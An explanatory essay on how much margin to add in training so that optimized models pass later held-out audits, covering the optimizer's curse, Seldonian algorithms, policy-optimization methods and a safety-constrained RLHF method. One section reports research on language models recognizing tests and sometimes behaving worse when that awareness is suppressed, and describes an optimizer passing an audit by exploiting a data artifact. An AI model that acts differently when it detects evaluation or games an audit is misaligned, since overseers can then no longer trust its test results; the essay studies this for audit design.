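# How much margin to add in training so that a model passes a later audit

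## Why optimized results fail later checks

People who build automated systems can seldom train them directly on what they want. A company wants a helpful assistant but has to train it on something measurable, such as user ratings, just as an engineer who wants a wing that won't break has to work with calculated stresses. Results that looked fine in training often fail a separate test later, so designers in several fields train or design to a stricter requirement than the test will impose. The methods for deciding how much stricter to be are quite different in machine learning, operations research and engineering.

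### The terms in one example

Suppose an email company is training a spam filter, and its managers will accept the filter only if it blocks no more than 2% of the mail that people want to receive. Nobody can observe all future mail, so during training the company counts how many of 2,000 wanted messages the filter blocks. That count is the *proxy*, the measurable quantity that training optimizes or constrains in place of the true goal. After training, the managers run the filter on another 2,000 wanted messages, called *held-out data* because the company kept them out of training. This later check is the *audit*, which uses its own data or procedure to accept or reject the result.

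The blocked share in a sample of 2,000 messages can differ from the true share by chance, so the managers check whether a *confidence bound* is below 2%. This bound is a value that lies above the true share with a stated probability, here 95%. The usual approximation adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed share. With 30 blocked messages (1.5%), this adds about 0.45 percentage points, so the bound is 1.95% and the filter passes. With 31, the bound is just over 2% and the filter fails.

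Suppose the company applies the same rule in training and stops once the filter blocks 30 of the training messages. Even if the filter's real rate were exactly 1.5%, a fresh sample would contain 30 or fewer blocked messages only about 55% of the time. This probability that a trained result clears the audit is the *pass rate*. To raise it, the company can add a *margin* by demanding more in training than the audit's threshold requires. One way to set the margin is to multiply the audit's error allowance (those 0.45 points) by an *inflation factor*, k. Setting k = 1 copies the audit exactly. Setting k = 2, as one learning algorithm does when it doubles its error bar before a safety test, lowers the limit in training from 30 blocked messages to 23. A filter whose real rate matched that lower limit would pass about 94% of the time. It would also let more spam through (the *loss from the margin*),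 because a filter that must spare more wanted mail has to be more lenient with everything.

Both pass rates hold only if the filter's real rate equals its rate in training, but after optimization the real rate is usually worse.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the problem in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high, because an option ranks first partly because it is good and partly because error raised its estimate.

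The effect is easiest to see when all the options are equally good. If ten options are all worth 0 and each is measured with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, the winner's score is the largest of ten random draws, which averages 1.54. A second measurement of the winner averages 0, so the first overstates its value by 1.54 on average. The average overstatement is 0.56 with two options and 0.85 with three. It keeps growing as options are added, but by less each time.

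This can happen even when the options are not equally good. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a proof in two steps. Call the chosen option C and the truly best option B, and define an option's error as its estimate minus its true value. C's estimate is at least as high as B's because C was chosen for having the highest estimate, and C's true value is no higher than B's because B is the best option. C's error is therefore at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero because nobody selected B for its estimate, so C's error averages zero or more.

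Real differences between the options shrink the curse. With three options, the overstatement falls from 0.85 to 0.54 when they lie one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 at three standard deviations. (The original paper printed 0.22 instead of 0.54; Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the mistake to their simulation and found that the curse fades more slowly than they had thought.) Errors that all the options share also shrink the curse, because they raise every score together and leave less luck to select on.

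Both effects show up in leaderboards for language models, which rank models by their scores on a fixed set of tasks. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with 173 entries. The researchers estimate that luck contributed 0.9 percentage points to the leading score of 79.2%, which two entries shared. This is far less than the ten-option example might suggest, because real entries differ in ability and tend to fail on the same hard tasks. The standard error of one score is about 1.8 points, so with 173 equal and independent entries the winning score would be roughly 2.7 standard errors too high, or nearly 5 points. An error of 0.9 points still matters when scores are close, since 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller. Xu and colleagues also took fresh measurements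 on 14 benchmarks. They split the tasks at random, picked the winner on one half and rescored it on the other, and the gap between the two scores averaged 2.38 points.

A confidence bound gives little protection if it is computed from the same data used for selection. In simulations in *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026), an ordinary 90% confidence interval around the winner contained the winner's true value less than 1% of the time when there was no real signal, and 89% of the time when the signal was strong. This is why audits use held-out data, even though training could have used any of the messages or tasks in the audit.

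*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the overstatement of the chosen option's value from regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option. In the ten-option example, regret is zero because all the options are equally good. The overstatement becomes a problem when somebody has promised a value of 1.54, or when the audit's threshold lies between 0 and 1.54.

### How large the false gains can be

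In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) asked how often published research makes this mistake. ("Winner's curse" is an older name for the same effect, from the study of auctions.) They searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that estimate a model from data, use it to find a better policy, and report how much better the policy is. A keyword search found 875 papers, a language model screened the titles and abstracts down to 111, and reading by hand left 55. Of these, 53 judged the new policy by a model's predictions of what would have happened. In 35 of the 53, it was the same model that the policy had been optimized against. Only nine papers reported a confidence interval for the improvement, and none of those intervals accounted for the optimization.

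To measure how large the error could be, Bastani and colleagues simulated refugee resettlement, in which algorithms send people to the cities where a model predicts they will find work. In the simulation, a refugee's chance of a job depended on the person and on the city but not on the combination of the two, so with every city filled to capacity, no reassignment could raise the expected employment rate. They trained on 33,000 simulated refugees, assigned another 1,000 among 43 locations, and evaluated the result with the method of a well-known 2018 study. The method estimated gains of around 60%. Published claims of gains from real refugee matching range from 22% to 75%.

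The simulation cannot establish that the published gains are also false, as its authors acknowledge. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), some of whom also wrote the 2018 study, rechecked the gains using the real records in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. Their simplest check uses only refugees whom the agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them, and gives more weight to the less likely placements. Two other checks combine such outcomes with the model's predictions. The model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points over the actual employment rate of 33.7%. On the original data and assignments, the three checks estimated gains of 14.2, 9.6 and 10.8 points. Two of the three confidence intervals included zero, so the evidence for a gain is weaker than the point estimates suggest, but the results do not point to a large overstatement.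 Bansak and colleagues think their models may have pulled extreme predictions toward the average, which would have acted as an unintended margin.

The two papers are compatible. Judging a policy by a model's own predictions can produce an apparent 60% gain where none exists, or it can give a roughly accurate estimate. The predictions alone are not enough to tell which has happened.

### Raising harm and lowering reward

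Some designers set a maximum for harm and others set a minimum for reward, but a safety margin works the same way in both cases. Let H be the estimated harm, L the limit and u the margin. The cautious requirement is H + u ≤ L. If reward is defined as the negative of harm, R = −H, then multiplying both sides by −1 gives R − u ≥ −L, so adding u to the estimate of harm is equivalent to subtracting u from the estimate of reward.

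Whether u is the same for every option matters more. A constant u shifts the threshold without changing the ranking, but a u that grows where data are scarce can change which option ranks first. Suppose option A has an estimated reward of 10 with an error bar of 1, and option B has 11 with an error bar of 4. B ranks first on the raw estimates, but subtracting one error bar from each puts A ahead, 9 to 7. Researchers use the term *pessimism* for scoring an option by a low estimate of its value, which is lower where there is less evidence.

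### Three reasons for failing an audit

*Sampling noise* explains the ten-option example. The filter happened to suit the 2,000 training messages, so it does a little worse on the next 2,000. More data reduces this noise at a known rate. Xu and colleagues show that the part of a top score due to luck falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. A designer can calculate the size of the noise from the sample size and the spread of the scores, and use it to set a suitable margin before the audit.

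*A proxy that measures the wrong thing* is a different problem, and more data of the same kind doesn't fix it. Perhaps all the company's sample messages came from office workers, and the filter blocks a lot of mail from small clubs and foreign relatives. Bastani and colleagues give an artificial example. The benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose to a peak just short of the maximum, then drops to zero at the maximum. An analyst with unlimited data fits a straight line. If the peak is 100 and occurs at 99% of the maximum dose, the line's typical error is under 6. The optimizer picks the maximum dose, where the line predicts a benefit of 99.5 and the true benefit is 0. Fitting a second line to separate data gives the same line, so the choice also passes a check that relies on another model of the same kind. Only measuring the real outcome at that dose would reveal the error.

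A margin based on the typical error of 6 would not help there. Sizing a margin for a faulty proxy requires measuring the gap between proxy and goal separately, in the region where the optimizer will end up. The shape of the errors matters as well as their average size. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the proxy as the goal plus an error. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.) Pushing the proxy up does little harm if the errors follow a normal distribution, but if very large errors are common enough, the options with the highest proxy scores can get worse as the score rises. This is one way to reach *overoptimization*, the stage of training at which the proxy still rises while the true goal falls. Researchers have studied overoptimization in the reward models used to train language models.

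*An optimizer that adapts to the measurement* is the hardest of the three to allow for. Suppose the training and audit messages all came from one archive, which stamps a header on them, and the filter learns to let through anything with that header. It now blocks none of the 2,000 audit messages, so it passes whether k is 1, 2 or 10, but the mail people receive is no less likely to be blocked. The right margin can't be calculated in advance, because the error depends on what the optimizer finds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) excludes such deliberate manipulation from its results because the models it tested were too weak for it, and warns that its formulas may stop holding once models are capable enough.

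Language models can now often tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed twelve models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. When a random test was compared with a random real conversation, the models had rated the test as more test-like roughly 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best. Whether models act on this ability is less settled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested, and another that recognizing a test and acting on it are separate abilities. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5,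 and in some cases the model became more likely to misbehave in scenarios built to tempt it. Doubt about whether a model is behaving differently because it recognizes a test can be enough to stop an audit. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model because it remarked so often that it was being tested.

This three-way division simplifies the one in *Embedded Agency* (2019), which follows work by Manheim and Garrabrant and lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Two of the four are ways for a proxy to measure the wrong thing. Actual failures also combine the reasons. A designer who sets the margin from past audits will cover both noise and a faulty proxy without having to distinguish them, provided the next system resembles the earlier ones. That condition fails if the optimizer has learned something new about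 the test.

### Four questions about any margin

Margins differ in their size and in how that size was chosen. The size is preferably stated in the audit's own units, so that a doubled error bar and a 50% stronger wing are at least roughly comparable. It may come from a formula, from trial and error, or from a convention whose origin few of its users remember. Only a formula shows explicitly which reasons for failure the margin covers.

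*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) analyzes the trade-off between expected improvement and the chance of passing an audit that accepts a new policy only if its estimated improvement is large compared with the standard error. The policy most likely to pass stays close to the existing one and makes a small, dependable improvement. Increasing the expected improvement beyond that point lowers the expected test score, and therefore the pass rate.

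Finally, the optimizer can sometimes satisfy the margin without achieving what the margin is meant to ensure. In the case of the spam filter with the archive header, it can do this at every value of k. Rerunning the audit on messages from a different source would expose this.

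## A learning algorithm that doubles its error bar before a safety test

Seldonian algorithms are machine-learning methods that test a model on held-out data before returning it, and return nothing if the model fails. A simple and widely taught version makes the error bar in training twice as wide as the one in the test, an inflation factor of k = 2. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues defined these methods in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) and named them after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

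Their aim was to move a difficult job from the user of a learning algorithm to its designer. A doctor knows that dangerously low blood sugar is unacceptable, but may not know how heavily to penalize it in a training objective. With a Seldonian algorithm, the user only supplies a measure of harm, g, scaled so that any value above zero is unacceptable, and a maximum failure probability, δ. The designer has to guarantee that

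Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data and a(D) is the model that the algorithm a returns. For the spam filter, g would be the share of wanted mail that the filter blocks, minus 0.02. Suppose δ is 5% and the company collects new data many times, running the algorithm each time. No more than 5% of the runs should return a filter that blocks over 2% of wanted mail.

An algorithm that never returns a model meets this requirement, because returning nothing counts as safe. A useful algorithm also has to pass its own test reasonably often, and the margin in training is meant to help it do so.

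### How the algorithm works

A tutorial, UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, sets out the procedure:

1. The algorithm splits the data into two parts, one for choosing a model (the candidate data) and one for testing it (the test data).
2. Using only the candidate data, it searches for the best-performing model among those it predicts will pass the test.
3. It computes an upper confidence bound on that one model's g from the test data.
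4. If the bound is zero or lower, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The bound in step 3 comes from Student's t-test. The model passes if

(average g on the test data) + t × σ / √n_test ≤ 0

where σ is the standard deviation of the individual g values, n_test is the number of test points, and t is a percentile of Student's t-distribution. For δ = 5% and several hundred test points, t is about 1.65.

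To predict the result in step 2, the algorithm computes nearly the same formula on the candidate data:

(average g on the candidate data) + k × t × σ / √n_test ≤ 0

The average and σ now come from the candidate data, but the sample size is still that of the safety test, because the formula predicts the test's result. According to the tutorial, k = 1 can work well when good performance and low harm go together. When they conflict, the search tends to overestimate how likely its chosen model is to pass, probably because it has overfitted the candidate data. To correct for this, the tutorial sets k = 2, which it calls "a hack".

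In UMass Amherst's *Candidate Selection*, the program enforces this rule with a penalty. A model that meets the inflated requirement gets its ordinary performance score. A model that misses it gets −100,000 minus the amount by which it missed, so any model predicted to pass scores higher than every model predicted to fail. Among failing models, the search still moves toward those closer to passing.

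Nobody derived the factor of 2 from a formula, and UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics* lists finding a more principled replacement as an open problem. *Beyond Prediction* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents a new Seldonian algorithm that still uses 2, and describes the choice as "empirically driven". The paper says the error bar needs inflating because of the optimizer's curse, which arises because the search compares many models on the same candidate data.

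An earlier method, described in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), used no fixed factor. It improved a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, using records of what happened under an older policy. The researchers used a fifth of the data to choose a candidate and the rest to test it. With little data, their search often found policies that seemed certain to pass and then failed. They therefore limited how far a new policy could move from the old one, and they set the limit by cross-validation: optimize on most of the data reserved for choosing a candidate, check the result on the remainder, and repeat with a different remainder. On a standard control problem, their most cautious version needed 900 recorded attempts to find a safe improvement without cross-validation and 400 with it. Cross-validation took far more computing time than doubling an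 error bar would, because each limit they tried required many optimizations.

### What doubling does to the pass rate

The following calculation is not from the Seldonian papers. It uses the normal distribution instead of Student's t, which makes almost no difference with hundreds of data points. Let s = σ/√n_test be the standard error of the test average, and let z be the normal quantile for the test's error level (1.645 for 5%). A model passes the test if its average g on the test data is −zs or lower. Training requires an average of −kzs or lower on the candidate data. When performance and safety conflict, the best-performing model that meets this requirement will have a candidate average right at the limit of −kzs.

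Suppose first that the candidate data happen to give the model's true g exactly. The test average then varies around −kzs with standard deviation s, and the model passes if the average comes out at −zs or lower. The model therefore has (k − 1)z standard errors to spare, and

pass rate = Φ((k − 1)z)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With k = 1 there is nothing to spare and the pass rate is 50%. With k = 2 it is Φ(1.645), or 95%. More generally, doubling the error bar turns a test with error level δ into one that the model passes with probability 1 − δ. This is a tidy result, and it may be part of the reason that 2 has worked well enough to survive.

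The candidate data are not exact, however. The candidate average and the test average both contain noise, and the variance of the difference between them is σ²/n_test + σ²/n_cand, which equals s²(1 + n_test/n_cand). The pass rate becomes

pass rate = Φ((k − 1)z / √(1 + n_test/n_cand))

If 40% of the data go to choosing the model and 60% to testing it, √(1 + n_test/n_cand) is 1.58 and the pass rate at k = 2 falls to about 85%. Restoring it to 95% requires k = 1 + 1.58, or about 2.6. The doubled bar is too small here because the training formula accounts for the size of the test set but not the candidate set. It sets the same requirement for a model chosen on 40 data points as for one chosen on 40,000, although the estimate from 40 points is far less reliable. Replacing 2 with 1 + √(1 + n_test/n_cand) would correct this without adding computing time.

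Even this formula assumes that the error in the candidate average is zero on average, and a search over many models makes it favourable instead. Let b be the resulting bias, in test standard errors. Treating the remaining noise as unchanged gives approximately

pass rate = Φ(((k − 1)z − b) / √(1 + n_test/n_cand))

A bias b of one standard error reduces the pass rate at k = 2 to 66%, and raising it back to 95% requires k to be about 3.2. The bias depends on the sample sizes, how many models the search tries, and how much those models differ. A designer could estimate b by cross-validation on the candidate data.

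| k | Pass rate with an exact candidate estimate | With noise, 40/60 split | With noise and a bias of one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 26% |
| 2 | 95% | 85% | 66% |
| 2.6 | 99.6% | 95% | 85% |
| 3.2 | over 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Suppose σ = 1 and there are 1,000 data points, with 400 for choosing the model and 600 for testing it. The standard error s is 0.041, so the test's error allowance is 0.067. To pass, the model's average g on the test data must be −0.067 or lower. The allowance in training is 0.134 at k = 2 and 0.173 at k = 2.58.

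The loss from the margin shrinks as data accumulate. With 100 times as many data points, every allowance falls to a tenth, and the extra loss from doubling the error bar is 0.007 instead of 0.067. Weber and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their algorithm will almost certainly return an acceptable model if some model meets the requirements with a little room to spare. Their proof works for any fixed inflation factor, because an error bar that shrinks to zero still does so when multiplied by a constant.

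The same arithmetic can help decide how to split the data, which UMass Amherst's tutorial also lists as an open problem. A larger test set narrows the test's error bar but leaves fewer points for the candidate estimate. For a 95% pass rate with 1,000 points and no selection bias, the total allowance in training is 0.188 with a 20/80 split, 0.173 with 40/60 and 0.178 with 50/50. The best split is close to 40/60, although the differences are small. Selection bias would favour giving more data to the search, as would a complicated model that needs a lot of data to perform well.

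### Why the safety guarantee holds for any k

The choice of k affects how often the algorithm returns a model and how well that model performs. It does not affect the guarantee, which comes entirely from the fresh test. A model whose true g is exactly zero has a 5% chance of passing, and a more harmful model has a smaller chance. This is true however the algorithm found the model, as long as the test data was not used in the search. At k = 0, the search would ignore the error bar and pick models whose estimated harm is right at the limit. Nearly all of them would fail the test, so the algorithm would almost always return "No Solution Found", but the 5% limit on harmful results would still hold.

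A larger k makes harmful results rarer than the guarantee requires, because fewer harmful models reach the test. With a 40/60 split and no selection bias, a model at the training limit is truly unacceptable about 9% of the time at k = 1 and 0.4% of the time at k = 2. The test then rejects nearly all of these unacceptable models.

The guarantee depends on the t-test being accurate, and the t-test assumes that the average of the test data is roughly normally distributed. Rare harms break this assumption. Suppose the limit is one harmful event in 2,000 cases and a model's true rate is one in 1,000, twice the limit. A test on 600 cases has a 55% chance of containing no harmful event. When that happens, every g value is the same, the standard deviation is zero, and the model passes. Inflating the error bar in training would not help if the candidate data contained no harmful event, because k would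 be multiplying a standard deviation of zero.

Designers can avoid the assumption by using Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds for any measurement with a known range, but this makes the error bar much wider. For harms that either happen or don't, the allowance with 600 test points and δ = 5% is 5 percentage points, so no model could pass a test with a 2% limit, even if it caused no harm in any of the 600 cases. A model that caused no harm would need about 3,750 test points to pass. The 2015 paper on policy improvement uses the term "semi-safe" for algorithms that would be safe except for a reasonable but false assumption such as normality.

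### Testing again after a failure

When an algorithm returns "No Solution Found", the user is tempted to change something and try again on the same test data. Thomas and colleagues use an example with two policies to explain why this is a problem. If each policy has a probability δ of wrongly passing the test and the user accepts whichever one passes, the chance of accepting a bad policy can be as high as 2δ.

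Suppose a designer submits ten models, each only just unacceptable, so that each has nearly a 5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the tests share data, the results may not be independent, and the only guarantee is that this chance is at most 50%, the sum of the ten probabilities. Reusing test data can also raise the error rate of a single test above 5%, because each rejection gives the designer information about the data, and a designer who adjusts the next model in response is gradually training on them.

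For this reason, UMass Amherst's tutorial says that each run after a failure needs entirely new test data. New data restore the 5% guarantee for each run, but not for the series as a whole. Ten runs on ten fresh datasets can still produce at least one false pass 40% of the time. A designer who wants a 5% limit across ten planned tests can run each one at 0.5%, which raises z from 1.645 to 2.576 and the test's allowance in the example from 0.067 to 0.105. Planning for repeated audits therefore requires making the audit stricter, which a larger k in training cannot replace.

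The harm from reusing test data in practice depends on how much the search learns from each test. Daedalus2, a version of the 2015 paper's algorithm, keeps improving a policy and never discards its old test data. The researchers accepted this violation because old test results seemed to have little influence on later candidates, while the growing test set made the bounds tighter. In simulations with an allowed error rate of 5%, the measured rate was below 0.6% on one problem and zero on the other two. These results suggest that mild, indirect reuse does little harm, but they do not apply to a user who reruns the algorithm until a candidate passes.

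### Experiments with grades and insulin

In the first of two demonstrations, Thomas and colleagues used records from 43,303 university students to predict grade point averages over the first three semesters from nine entrance exam scores. They defined undesirable behaviour as a large gap between the average prediction errors for men and for women. Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) predicted grades that were much too high for men and much too low for women. Two Seldonian versions of regression kept the gap within 0.05 grade points with about 95% probability.

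The second demonstration used a detailed simulator of the metabolism of people with type 1 diabetes. A policy decides how much insulin a person injects before a meal, and the undesirable outcome is an increase in hypoglycemia, or dangerously low blood sugar. The algorithm evaluates a new policy on old records using *importance sampling*, which gives each recorded outcome more weight if the new policy would have been more likely to choose the same doses. This weighting is needed because different doses would have led to different outcomes. Over 200 trials, a standard algorithm often proposed policies that increased hypoglycemia, even though its objective included a penalty for it. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it could improve on the initial policy with three to six months of data.

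Zero failures in 200 trials is good evidence of a low failure rate, though it is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. Because safety does not depend on k, neither result is evidence that 2 is the right factor. Evidence about the factor would come from measuring how often an algorithm returns a model and how much accuracy it loses.

Weber and colleagues measured accuracy and how often a model was returned for their algorithm, THEIA, which limits the effects that a model's predictions have on people after deployment. In one experiment, a classifier predicted whether young people leaving foster care would find full-time work, and a positive prediction could lead to more financial aid. The predictions were based on real records, and the effects were simulated with a formula. With little data, THEIA's accuracy was about 90%, slightly below that of methods with no guarantee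 about these effects, and the gap closed as the data grew. THEIA returned a model 90% of the time once it had an eighth of the available data. When predictions had very little influence on the outcome, which made the signal hard to separate from noise, accuracy fell from 95% to 90% and THEIA returned a model less often. These losses combine the effects of the doubled error bar, the test and the constraint itself, so they are an upper limit on the loss from doubling the error bar.

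### Choosing the margin from the expected test score

A designer who knows how the audit works can put the pass rate directly into the training objective. Inference-aware policy optimization, which Bastani and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this for audits that judge a new policy by its *z-score*, the estimated improvement divided by its standard error. The method computes a range of policies, from the one with the highest expected z-score to the one with the highest expected improvement, so the designer can choose a trade-off between the two.

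Policies with high z-scores are partly random. The audit uses data from an experiment that assigned treatments at random, and only people who received a treatment the new policy might have chosen provide information about that policy. If the policy always picks a single best treatment for each person, few people in the experiment will have received the one it picks, so the effective sample is small and the error bar is wide. Randomizing some people's treatment, especially those whose outcomes are hard to predict, keeps the error bar narrower. For the policy with the highest expected improvement, adding more people to the test can lower the expected z-score if their outcomes are noisy enough.

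To pick one policy from the range, the designer sets ζ, a limit on how much squared standard error a change may add per unit of expected improvement. A designer who wants an improvement of λ and an expected z-score of at least Z should keep ζ below 2λ/Z².

This rule is closely related to the inflation factor k. A z-score has a standard deviation of 1, so a policy whose expected z-score equals the audit's threshold of 1.645 (k = 1) passes only half the time. Requiring an expected z-score of 3.29 (k = 2) raises the pass rate to 95%, but under the rule ζ must then be four times smaller. Bastani and colleagues note that their bound is loose, so the true expected z-score may be higher than Z. However, the method relies on a model's predictions of the improvement, which are still subject to the optimizer's curse.

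Their largest test used data from an experiment in which a US pharmacy chain sent about 680,000 patients one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, or no message. The researchers trained a model on 70% of the patients and looked for a policy for choosing the best message for each person. The model predicted that sending each patient the message with the highest predicted effect would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. On the test data, the measured increase was 3.5% and was not statistically significant. A policy from the inference-aware range also had a measured increase of 3.5%, but this one was significant at the 95% level. That policy left the choice of message partly to chance for about half the patients. Another policy's increase was significant at the 99% level, but it was only half as large, and the policy used some randomness for everyone.

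In this case the first step toward a higher pass rate barely reduced the measured improvement, while the second halved it. The evidence is weaker than a single planned audit would provide, because the researchers evaluated the whole range on the test data and seem to have picked these two policies by their results.

A simulation of refugee placement gave similar results. The researchers generated three datasets. The best location for a refugee did not depend on personal characteristics in the first, depended on them slightly in the second, and depended on them moderately in the third. The model predicted very large employment gains in all three. In the first dataset, where no gain was possible, no policy in the inference-aware range passed the audit, which is the correct outcome. In the second, the policy with the highest predicted gain did not reach significance, but inference-aware policies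 with similar gains reached the 99% level. In the third, the ordinary policy barely passed at 95%, and the inference-aware policies again reached 99%.

### Testing several candidates at once

A Seldonian algorithm runs its safety test on only one candidate. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) presents two methods for a simpler kind of decision, in which a company or agency treats everyone whose score is above some cutoff. Both methods use a fifth of the data to choose cutoffs and the rest to test them.

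The first method, CSPI, replaces the pass-or-fail prediction in training with an estimated probability of passing. It multiplies this probability by the estimated gain and picks the cutoff with the highest product. A cutoff with a gain of 1 and a 90% chance of passing would beat one with a gain of 2 and a 40% chance, because the products are 0.9 and 0.8. CSPI needs no inflation factor because the product already balances the chance of passing against the gain.

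Like the doubled error bar, the estimated probability wrongly treats the gain measured on the smaller part of the data as exact. With four test points for every candidate point, the pass-rate formula above implies that an estimated 95% chance of passing is really about 77%, even before accounting for any selection bias. Cho and colleagues also observe that these probabilities are too optimistic when the data are noisy.

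Their second method, CSPI-MT, sends several cutoffs to the test. It starts with the cutoff most likely to pass and adds others with larger estimated gains, as long as all of them still look likely to pass. The test then widens its error bars to keep the chance of any false pass at the agreed level. Neighbouring cutoffs treat mostly the same people, so their results rise and fall together. The method accounts for this, so it widens the error bars less than it would for unrelated candidates. Making several attempts on one set of test data is legitimate here because the designer fixes the list of candidates before seeing any results.

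At an error level of 5%, both methods passed more than twice as often as a t-test version of the 2015 algorithm in two artificial settings. They passed 50% more often on resampled data from a French experiment with job-search counselling. Some of this improvement comes from a better estimator, which uses predicted outcomes to reduce noise and so narrows the test's error bar. The artificial settings also favoured the new methods because their prediction model had the correct form. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of a better margin, but it suggests that designers can gain a lot by making the audit more precise before they decide how much margin to add.

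### Learning and testing on the same data

Splitting the data widens the test's error bar, by 41% if the test uses half the data. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) avoids the split by limiting how much the choice of policy can depend on any single data point.

The method computes a lower confidence bound for each policy on the full dataset, adds random noise to the bounds and to the passing threshold, and keeps a small number of policies whose noisy bounds clear the noisy threshold. The noise makes the selection *stable*, meaning that replacing one person's record can change the probability of any particular selection only slightly. Stability limits how much the selection can favor policies that look good because of chance errors in the data, so a later test on the same data is still informative. To account for the remaining dependence between the selection and the test, the method tests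 at a stricter error level.

The extra margin can be quite small. With the settings in the paper's experiments, the formula reduces an allowed error rate of 10% to about 8.1%, which widens the error bar for a single policy by roughly 9%. Testing more than one policy widens the error bar further, and the added noise sometimes makes the method discard a good policy.

Cho and colleagues tried the method on data from a technology company that wanted to choose which users should receive text messages. They had 2,949 possible policies and test data on about 13,000 users. An acceptable policy had to improve user retention without raising messaging costs by more than 50%. Compared with splitting the data or correcting for all 2,949 policies at once, the new method found acceptable policies up to 300% more often and achieved gains up to 150% larger. It made no false approvals in the simulations, although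 the setting allowed a 10% error rate, so even this method was stricter than necessary. Its advantage should be greatest when, as here, there are many candidates and weak effects, while a simple split should work nearly as well when data is plentiful.

### Harm that the measure leaves out

All of these methods deal with sampling noise, and none helps if g leaves out something that matters. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge in the 2017 paper that the framework does not address undesirable behaviours that the user never considered.

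In their foster-care and lending experiments, Weber and colleagues compared THEIA with earlier Seldonian-style algorithms that enforced common definitions of fairness, such as equal error rates between groups. The earlier algorithms often needed less data than THEIA to return a model. But when the researchers checked how the predictions affected people's finances and prospects, those models did not keep both groups at least as well off as under the previous classifier. An optimizer can meet this kind of fairness constraint with any margin the designer chooses and still leave one group worse off, because the constraint applies only to the predictions, not to their later effects on people.

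## Language models trained under an inflated limit on harm

Counting a chatbot's harmful answers would require people to read and judge each one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, HC-RLHF, that uses a second model to estimate harm and applies the Seldonian procedure to its estimates. HC-RLHF trains the language model under an inflated limit on estimated harm, then tests it on held-out prompts. It inflates the limit by far more than earlier Seldonian algorithms, which doubled the error bar.

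### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a standard way to train a chatbot to give answers people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A single score works badly when helpfulness and safety conflict, as when a user asks for help with a crime. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore asked crowdworkers to rank answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The harm rankings train a *cost model*, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. If two answers have costs C₁ and C₂, the predicted probability that people will rank the first as more harmful is

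1 / (1 + e^−(C₁ − C₂))

A difference of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%.

Rankings alone are not enough to tell whether either answer is acceptable, since adding 5 to every cost leaves the differences between costs unchanged. Dai and colleagues also had crowdworkers label each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They trained the cost model to give safe answers negative costs and unsafe answers positive ones, with zero as the boundary.

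Safe RLHF maximizes the average reward while limiting the average cost. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to limit the cost of every answer, but reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that. They instead required that "average cost + d ≤ 0", where d is a margin they set by hand, at 0 in the first of three rounds of training and at 3 in the other two. Over the three rounds, the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%. The margin was only one cause, because the researchers also kept adding prompts that had defeated earlier versions.

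### A margin at least ten times the test's allowance

HC-RLHF replaces the hand-set d with a multiple of the standard deviation of the costs. Training requires

average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ τ

where τ is the limit, normally zero. The usual t-test follows, on 4,000 held-out data points with an allowed error rate of 10%. The multiplier is

K = ρ₁ × t_B/√B + ρ₂ × t_n/√n_s

Here B is the number of answers in a training batch, n_s is the number of test points, and t_B and t_n are the matching percentiles of Student's t-distribution. Chittepu and colleagues set ρ₁ = 4 and ρ₂ = 2 because these values balanced safety and helpfulness well in their experiments.

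The first term allows for training in batches, which give only a noisy estimate of the average cost. The second is twice the error bar on the test average. With 4,000 test points, that error bar is 0.020 standard deviations, so the second term is 0.041.

The size of the first term depends on what counts as a batch. Each of the four processors handled 16 prompts at a time and generated two answers to each, for 32 answers per processor and 128 in total. Training, however, used the average and standard deviation of the latest 256 costs on each processor, or 1,024 in total. The table gives K for all three readings.

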